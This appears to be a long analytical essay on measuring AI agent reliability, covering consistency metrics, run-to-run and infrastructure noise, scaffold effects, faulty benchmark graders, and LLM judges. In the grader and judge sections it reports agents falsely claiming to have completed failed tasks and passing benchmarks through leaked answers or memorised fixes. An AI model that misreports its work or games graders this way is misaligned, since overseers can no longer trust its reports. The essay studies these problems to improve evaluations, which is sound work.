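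Sequential testing cut the number of trials from 100 to 22, a saving of 78%, and it took exactly 22 every time. This happens when an agent never fails, because an unbroken run of passes always reaches the stopping boundary at the same point. The saving would be smaller for an agent that fails one trial in ten. The full system's saving of 100% comes from analyzing old transcripts instead of running the agent. But the paper notes that detecting a regression requires new transcripts from the new version, so a release check still has to run the agent.

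*UserSWE* (2026) gives better support for the underlying idea that a finer measure gets more information from each trial. It ran eleven programming agents on the same 72 tasks and compared all 55 pairs. Task resolution distinguished the agents in five pairs, and a finer-grained score distinguished them in 17. But that score measures how well the agents did, while a fingerprint records only how they behaved. A new version that finds Mei Davis's order in two steps instead of five would have a different fingerprint, but that would not be a reason to block its release.

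## Experiments that repeat and disturb the same tasks

The formulas for a success rate show how much chance could matter. Researchers have to rerun a real agent on the same tasks to find out how much its results vary, then change one thing at a time to find out what disrupts it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

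They used two sets of tasks. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and its validation set has 165 of them. The other set was 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each set had one scaffold, which all the models shared. The experiment had four conditions:

- **Repetition.** Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed that setting.
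- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o rewrote every instruction in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users. A formal question about the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".
- **Tool faults.** The test harness injected timeouts, server errors and similar failures into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.
- **Changed formats.** The tools returned the same information in a different form. A departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and `flight_number` became `flightNumber`.

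After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. An LLM judge then searched the transcript for broken rules.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The paper argues that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list in advance the requests, web pages and tools an agent will meet, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. It measures behavior instead. The group's online dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the two sets of tasks:

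| Dimension | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the actions and the cost are similar in repeated runs | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | The success rate under paraphrases, faults or changed formats, as a share of the normal rate | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43 to 0.84 |
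| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety is calculated separately:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose the shop's agent scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and commits a severe, irreversible violation in 1% of trials. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

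However, the safety score is an average, so minor violations in 4% of trials also produce a score of 0.99. A release gate therefore needs the number of severe violations as well as the score.

### How the outcome-consistency score works

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task all end the same way. If $p$ is the share of runs that pass a task, that task scores $(2p-1)^2$, and the agent's score $C_{\text{out}}$ is the average over all tasks.

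If an agent passes four of five runs of a task, $p = 0.8$ and the task's score is $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$. Three passes give 0.04. Five passes and five failures both give 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs rather than success.

The steep drop from 1 to 0.36 can make an agent look worse than it is, so it helps to convert the score into the share of pairs of runs that disagree. When an agent passes a task in four runs out of five, four of the ten pairs disagree. In general, with five runs per task, the share is $0.625 \times (1 - C_{\text{out}})$. The 15 agents scored from 0.55 to 0.87, so between 8 and 28 of every 100 tasks would flip between pass and fail across two runs of an unchanged agent.

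The older figures in the preprint come from a faulty formula, which overestimated the variation between runs and gave a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. The agent with four passes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Several readers reported the error, and the final version corrects it.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy, the paper's term for the success rate, improved much more than reliability. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

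The contrast is partly a matter of scale, because the least reliable agent already scored 0.69, which left little room for improvement. The rise from 0.69 to 0.87 closes 58% of the gap to a perfect score, while the rise from 16.7% to 80.0% closes 76%. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than in the raw figures.

Repeated runs showed that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but perform them in a different order. Scores for the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. A different order matters to an auditor reviewing the agent's work, but it isn't necessarily a fault, and the paper allows teams to leave this measure out. Resource use also varied, with scores that imply a standard deviation of roughly 21% to 39% of the mean for the same task.

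#### Paraphrases and tool faults

Paraphrasing the questions lowered success rates more than tool faults did. According to the dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed, and the remaining agent kept 62%. With paraphrased questions, the agents kept between 66% and 100%, with a median of 82%. Even the most reliable agent's success rate fell from 68.5% to about 53%. A team that tests its refund agent only on neatly written requests could overestimate the agent's success with real customers by a similar amount.

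Rabanser and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, but the experiment's design may partly explain it, because fewer faults probably reached the agents than the 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. Errors would therefore reach an agent in only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 2.1%, of its calls. If an agent made ten calls per trial, no errors would reach it in 81% of trials.

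The paraphrases didn't always keep the meaning. One rewrite of the Eiffel Tower question added the names France and Paris, which made the task easier, and asked for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. In an example from a more aggressive setting, "3 checked bags" became three bags the customer would have "with me", which could easily mean hand luggage. Some of the loss the paper attributes to wording may therefore come from changes to the task. A team that copies this experiment should have a person check the paraphrases.

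τ-bench is too small to say much about wording. *GPT-5.2*, another page of the dashboard, gives a success rate of 60.3% on the airline tasks and a paraphrase score of 0.87. That amounts to a loss of about eight points, or two tasks out of 26.

#### Confidence

Predictability has two parts, which developed differently. Calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident about the tasks it passes than the ones it fails. An agent that passes 75% of its tasks could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 75% confidence on every task, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which refunds to check.

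Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. The paper also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Across both sets of tasks, the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80.0%, scored 0.54. A team that sent that agent's least confident cases to a person for review would be choosing them almost at random.

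#### Broken rules

Newer models broke far fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the dashboard shows at least one violation in 64% of cases for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the 15 models, and in 5% for GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The safety figures depend on the judgments of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed. The severity weights also look lenient in places. The judge's instructions class a leak of personal data as high severity, but the score counts it as medium, with half the weight of a destructive action.

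### Are the measures independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe the four dimensions as "independent of raw capability". The concepts are independent of capability, since a weak agent can be dependable within its limits, but the scores may not be. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether the twelve metrics behind the dimensions were correlated with one another, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. Whether the scores are correlated with accuracy is a more basic question, and the dashboard's figures are enough for a rough check.

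Outcome consistency has to rise as success approaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.88 at 97%. It also rises as success approaches 0%, because very weak agents fail consistently. On GAIA, an agent with a success rate of 12.9% and one with 79.2% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

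Between those extremes, the consistency score adds information to the success rate. The dashboard's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a success rate of 62.8% on GAIA, and the GAIA table gives an outcome consistency of 0.60. Another agent in that table has a slightly higher success rate, 68.5%, and a consistency of 0.84. Between two runs, about 25 in every 100 tasks would change outcome for GPT-5.5 and only about ten for the other agent, a difference that their success rates would not have predicted.

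Predictability is much more closely tied to accuracy. Its score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual result. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose an agent is always 100% confident. The squared difference is 0 for each pass and 1 for each failure, so its predictability score equals its success rate. If its success rate doubled from 40% to 80%, its predictability score would double too, even though it would be no better at predicting when it fails. The same is true of its calibration score. All 15 agents in the paper were severely overconfident on τ-bench, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from the improvement in accuracy.

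Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, about 0.93 with predictability and about 0.4 with outcome consistency. The overall reliability score therefore ranks the agents in nearly the same order as their success rates. A team can get information beyond the success rates by looking at outcome consistency, discrimination and the paraphrase results separately.

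As long as agents are imperfect, two with the same success rate can differ in whether they fail the same tasks every time. Some people will object that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, so these experiments are redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent and could safely claim certainty, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

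The reply is convincing for capability suites, where success rates are often between 30% and 80%. It is weaker for regression suites. At a 97% success rate, outcome consistency is always at least 0.88, so a threshold on it adds little to the success rate. Paraphrasing the tasks is more useful there because it can reveal that the agent depends on the exact wording of tasks it has passed for months.

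The paper suggests that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot to production. The levels should be higher for agents that act on their own than for assistants whose work a person reviews. A programmer can discard an assistant's bad suggestion, but when an agent issues refunds on its own, no one catches a wrong one before it reaches the customer.

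### Variation from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited to two sets of tasks with one scaffold each. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in programming agents in a larger experiment, with 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified across three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The success rate from a single run through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They conclude that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

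If each version's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two runs of the same version would then differ by more than four points about one time in 20. If the team runs each version five times and compares the averages, that margin falls to just under two points.

The margin is wider for a smaller suite or a less consistent agent. For an agent as consistent as GPT-5.5 is on GAIA, the margin is 7.6 points when each of the 165 tasks is run once and 3.4 points when each is run five times. These margins cover only the variation between runs of the same tasks, so a claim about how the agent will perform for next month's customers needs a wider margin.

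Sampling in the model is only one cause of this variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* adds the behavior of outside services and the design of the scoring function. Rabanser and colleagues point to small rounding differences in the hardware, which depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A team can't turn these off, but it can average results over repeated runs.

### Effects of the machine

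If two versions ran under different conditions, averaging does not remove the effect of that difference. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on machines with different amounts of computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with the most resources than with the least (p < 0.01).

The machine can affect the result because a programming agent installs software, runs code and repeats tests while it works. If its container has no spare memory, a brief spike in memory use can end the trial, however good the agent's solution was. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, describes two effects across the six setups. Extra resources mainly prevent these accidental failures, up to about three times what a task specifies. Beyond that,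 they help agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

At three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the rise in the success rate was well within the noise. This is a sensible limit because it removes most of these errors without making the tasks noticeably easier. The best multiple will differ for other suites, so each team has to measure its own.

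*Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a set of notes on the experiment, advises skepticism about differences below three points unless the setups are documented. This threshold seems too lenient for comparisons between very different machines, where the measured effect was twice as large. If a team tested the old version on small machines in spring and the new one on large machines in autumn, even a six-point improvement could come entirely from the hardware. A hundred more runs would reduce the random error but not this bias. The team could remove it by rerunning the old version alongside the new one on identical machines.

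Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that such problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that scored 70% on those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set.

The company that hosts a model can also affect how well an agent completes tasks. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts, runs the airline tasks of Barres and colleagues on the same models at different hosts, keeping the tasks, simulated customer and grading the same. It uses the results to decide where to send requests that involve tools. A team that changes hosts should therefore test the agent again, as it would for any new version.

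### Effects of the scaffold

A new scaffold can have a far larger effect than any of this. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the Princeton group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate nearly doubled when the programmer Nicholas Carlini replaced the group's own scaffold with one based on Claude Code. The group's leaderboard page for *Claude Code* lists the new rate as 77.78% on the hard version of the tasks, and correcting some grading errors raised it further.

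The effect is not always that large. In GitHub's comparison of scaffolds on TerminalBench 2.0, the gaps for nearly every model were within the ordinary spread between runs. Because the size of the effect varies, no general correction is possible. A team that changes the model and the scaffold in the same release can't tell which of them changed the score without at least one extra set of runs, with the new model in the old scaffold.

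Faults in a scaffold can also look like properties of the agent. While preparing the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues found that their GAIA scaffold lacked a component for reading Excel files, so the agent had failed every task with an `.xlsx` attachment. Such a fault lowers the success rate but raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

They also closed three routes to the correct answers. The agent could reach a file that contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own agents, measured the effect of such access on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. When it sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for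 Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

The gap between the two models grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. A fair comparison therefore needs more than identical conditions, because a flaw in a shared environment can help one version more than the other.

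## Audits of whether a pass means the task was done

A grader can pass incorrect work or fail correct work. Running more trials doesn't reduce these errors, because the same grader tends to make the same mistake each time. People have to check its results against what the agent did.

### How grader errors change a success rate

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of bad work that the grader accepts and $b$ the share of good work that it rejects. The reported rate is

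$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose the shop's agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of the completed tasks and accepts 20% of the failed ones. The grader then passes 63 of the 70 completed tasks and 6 of the 30 failed ones, so the measured success rate is 69%. This is close to the true rate of 70% because the errors nearly cancel, even though the grader was wrong about 13 tasks.

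Fixing only one kind of error can make the score less accurate. If the team reads only the failed transcripts, it will find the seven good trials among them and correct the grader. The score then rises to 76%, six points above the true success rate, because nobody looked for the six bad trials among the passes.

The errors also shrink real differences between versions. Each point of real change moves the reported rate by $1-a-b$, here 0.7 points, so a ten-point regression shows up as a seven-point one and takes roughly twice as many trials to detect. A perfect agent would score 90%, so no version could reliably clear a gate set at 95%.

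Comparisons between versions are least reliable when the grader's error rates differ from one version to the next. Suppose the new version's true success rate falls to 65%, but its bad work looks more plausible and the grader accepts 40% of it. The reported rate rises from 69% to 72.5%, so the team releases a worse agent.

### A do-nothing agent and a checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates faults in grading from faults in the task. A test has outcome validity if a passing grade means that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if the agents that can complete the task are exactly those with the ability the test is meant to measure.

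τ-bench's airline tasks fail the second requirement. Some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that returns only empty messages also leaves the database as it was, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

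A new version of the agent that had lost access to all its tools could therefore still score about 38%. A team can easily measure this baseline by running a do-nothing agent before it sets a threshold. It can then make the tests with forbidden requests harder to pass by accident, for instance by requiring the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't be changed.

The airline tasks had other problems. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out.

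Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist from 17 widely used sets of agent tasks and applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated inputs covered too little. Faults in text matching inflated scores on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, by 5.2%.

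A small error rate can change a ranking when scores are close. Earlier work that the paper cites found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct solution, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

Several items on the checklist apply directly to the water-bottle refund:

- **Text searches should handle negation and lists.** The grader looks for "54.04" in the agent's messages, so "I can't refund $54.04" would satisfy it. So would a message that listed every possible sum.
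- **The expected database should allow for every acceptable result.** If the shop's policy permits a refund either to a card or as store credit, and the customer has no preference, the grader should accept both.
- **The grader should also check records that should not have changed.** Otherwise an agent could return the bottle, cancel an unrelated order and pass.
- **Pilot runs should look for odd patterns.** An easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and success on only the hard tasks may point to a shortcut.

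A shortcut is any way to satisfy the grader without doing the work. It may exist because the agent can reach the answer or because the check is too easy to pass. Under the checklist, teams should therefore keep answers isolated from the agent and clear old data before each task. Some testers also check the run itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of a programming benchmark, reports that the benchmark's graders give zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

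Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and this cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction. This is one case, and CVE-Bench's grading is unusually complex, so the checklist may help less on suites with simpler graders.

### CORE-Bench, where the score was too low

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the set of tasks on reproducing scientific results. Anthropic says one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

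The scaffold probably accounts for most of that gain, since the Princeton group measured 77.78% with the Claude Code scaffold before further grading corrections. By that reckoning, about 36 of the 53 points came from the scaffold and about 17 from the corrections, although the split might have differed if the corrections had come first. Seventeen points would still be much larger than the differences of two or three points that many teams try to measure between versions.

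A faulty task can also favor one model over another. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, where agents were told to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it did better. A team comparing two versions of an agent on such tasks could reject the one that follows instructions more closely.

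### OpenAI's two audits of programming tasks

A SWE-bench task gives an agent a description of a problem in a real code repository. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

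| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the agent has no need to follow | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In a task of the second kind, the original programmer fixed three problems at once. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.

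The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faults of this kind are probably concentrated. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If no one could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. In that case, a regression gate at 95% would have been meaningless, because an agent could reach it only with inside knowledge.

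Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

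OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Experienced engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

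This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Both figures may be too low because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so because the tests were lax, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had access to the answer. Scores dropped when Cursor closed off such access, which suggests that access to answers played a part.

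### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Sound tests may still leave out much of what the people responsible for a project care about. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

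Maintainers disagree with one another and with their past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%, and METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the automated success rate and the share of tasks with an acceptable change from 35 percentage points to 24. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

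METR acknowledges that its error bars understate the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline rests on only 47 human changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. By a rough calculation, that alone would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 30 points, which is still large.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others for more serious faults, such as passing the tests without solving the problem or breaking other code. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still roughly half the automated ones.

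The comparisons between models are the most useful results for a release gate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, for a total of 63, but its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was substantially weaker. A team that relied on the tests would have overestimated the improvement from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and underestimated the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

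The study has clear limits. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it examined, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

METR and OpenAI can both be right about how often tests reject good work, though their results seem to conflict. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one problem. OpenAI found that most of the hard tasks it examined had tests that could reject good work. But a test that could reject a correct solution may still be rejecting a wrong one in a given case, and maintainers also reject working code for other reasons. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

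### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has built maintainers' judgment into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that developers created from the projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each. Few product teams could match that total of over 6,000 hours.

Each task has blocking criteria, which a maintainer would insist on, and others that affect only the score. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The criteria cover more than behavior:

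- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- The change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how much it alters.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct solution does not fail because of a function name.
- An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability.

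A task's writer checks for lax grading by submitting a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and for overly strict grading by submitting a valid solution that differs from the reference. Lu and colleagues say false positives are 81% rarer than in SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post they apply the 81% to all grading errors, compared with several benchmarks. The tasks are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

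Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added 43% more blocking criteria. When the benchmark launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are averages. A change that clears every blocking criterion is acceptable but can still lose points on the other criteria, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score.

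Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. The stricter criteria may explain some of this, but the tasks also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grading.

OpenAI and Cognition disagree about what counts as a grader error. OpenAI treats tests for unstated requirements as faults, while Cognition adds such requirements on purpose and calls this thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighboring code, Cognition expects the agent to fix both.

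The two positions agree more than they seem to, because OpenAI's later audit criticizes only requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer. Deciding which requirements those are is hard. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking criterion because a later edit to the function could separate the lines. A maintainer has good reason to object to the change, but a team that only needs the program to work might call the failing verdict a grader error.

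I would settle such cases before the trial, by asking whether two people who know the work would reach the same verdict.

 Anthropic makes this its standard for a good task: two experts should independently agree on whether a trial passed.

### How well LLM judges recognize failure

Code cannot check whether an agent explained a refund clearly or whether a research summary is balanced, so teams use an LLM judge for qualities like these. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" and using a separate judge for each quality.

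Researchers need trials whose outcome they already know to measure a judge's errors. Advani studied false successes, where an agent claims to have completed a task it failed, in 1,879 trials from AppWorld and the 9,876 from τ²-bench.

Advani applied two sets of text patterns to the closing messages in τ²-bench. One set matches claims of completion, such as "has been processed", and the other matches admissions of failure and transfers to a human. A trial counted as a false success if its closing message matched only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This produced 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

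AppWorld's agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so identifying what they reported required no text patterns. A trial is a false success if the agent recorded success but the automatic check found a failure.

| Setting | Failed trials | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 442 | 3% |
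| AppWorld, trials with a recorded status | 1,879 | 76% |

The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on τ²-bench. Qwen tended to write long explanations of why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Both sets of labels should be read with care. On τ²-bench, an agent would count as a false success if it sent a refund to the wrong card and truthfully said it had issued a refund, or if it did the right thing in a task whose reference answer was wrong. The AppWorld figure leaves out trials in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Advani's counts include 1,042 such trials for the two agent designs in the study. Counting them as failures lowers the share from 76% to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

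#### The judges' scores

Advani gave five judge models a sample of about 300 τ²-bench transcripts and asked each to rate whether the agent had completed the task and to give a confidence level. Advani scored each judge by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

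Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any judge, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. Having the judge go through the transcript step by step or giving it a list of points to verify hardly helped. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, the judge scored 0.63.

Confident wording seems to be part of the cause. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed trials 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent claimed to have finished than when it admitted failure, though a sound judge would rate both as failures.

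The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, looks even worse but is much weaker evidence, because the sample contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no real successes. A perfect judge would say that none of the 200 agents had completed the task, and could score about 0.5. The figure therefore can't show whether judges distinguish success from failure.

Advani proposes a simple statistical classifier instead, trained on the words in the transcripts. On τ²-bench tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and took about a millisecond per transcript, compared with four seconds for a judge. But it scored below 0.7 when it was trained on airline trials and applied to retail ones, or the reverse. Recovering most of the loss took 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain.

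The paper also says the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. But the reported precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's transcripts were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's, so the comparison isn't fair. When 45% of cases are false successes, reviewers who look at a tenth of the cases can find at most 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

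The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. Current models are much stronger, and the newest of the five was the best on τ²-bench, so the limit of 0.65 may not apply to today's judges. A team can measure its own judge the same way, by running it on trials that a database check has already graded and counting the false passes and false failures.

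### Repairs that have worked

State checks have the clearest measured benefit. The database showed that 82.5% of the τ²-bench trials in Advani's study succeeded. Relying on the agents' claims would have raised the success rate to 88.7% by also passing the 616 trials in which the agent wrongly claimed success. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic likewise recommends confirming that an order exists in the shop's records instead of looking for a confirmation page. But a state check can't tell a correct refusal from an agent that did nothing.

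Reference solutions prove that a task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. They would expose a shop task whose expected refund was wrong, but not most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, where every task came with a human solution that passed the tests. A second correct solution, built differently, reveals an overly strict test, and a deliberately wrong one reveals a lax test. In the water bottle task, the wrong solution might exchange the chair and quote both sums.

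Reading transcripts catches faults that people miss when they look only at the task. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks when it focused on those a strong model kept failing. Anthropic considers a task that no frontier model passes in 100 trials more likely to be broken than too hard.

Reviewers have to read passed trials as well as failed ones. If a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen passed refund trials and finds four that should have failed, the estimated share of bad passes is 8%, with a plausible range from 3% to 19%. This estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to correct a success rate to the nearest percentage point.

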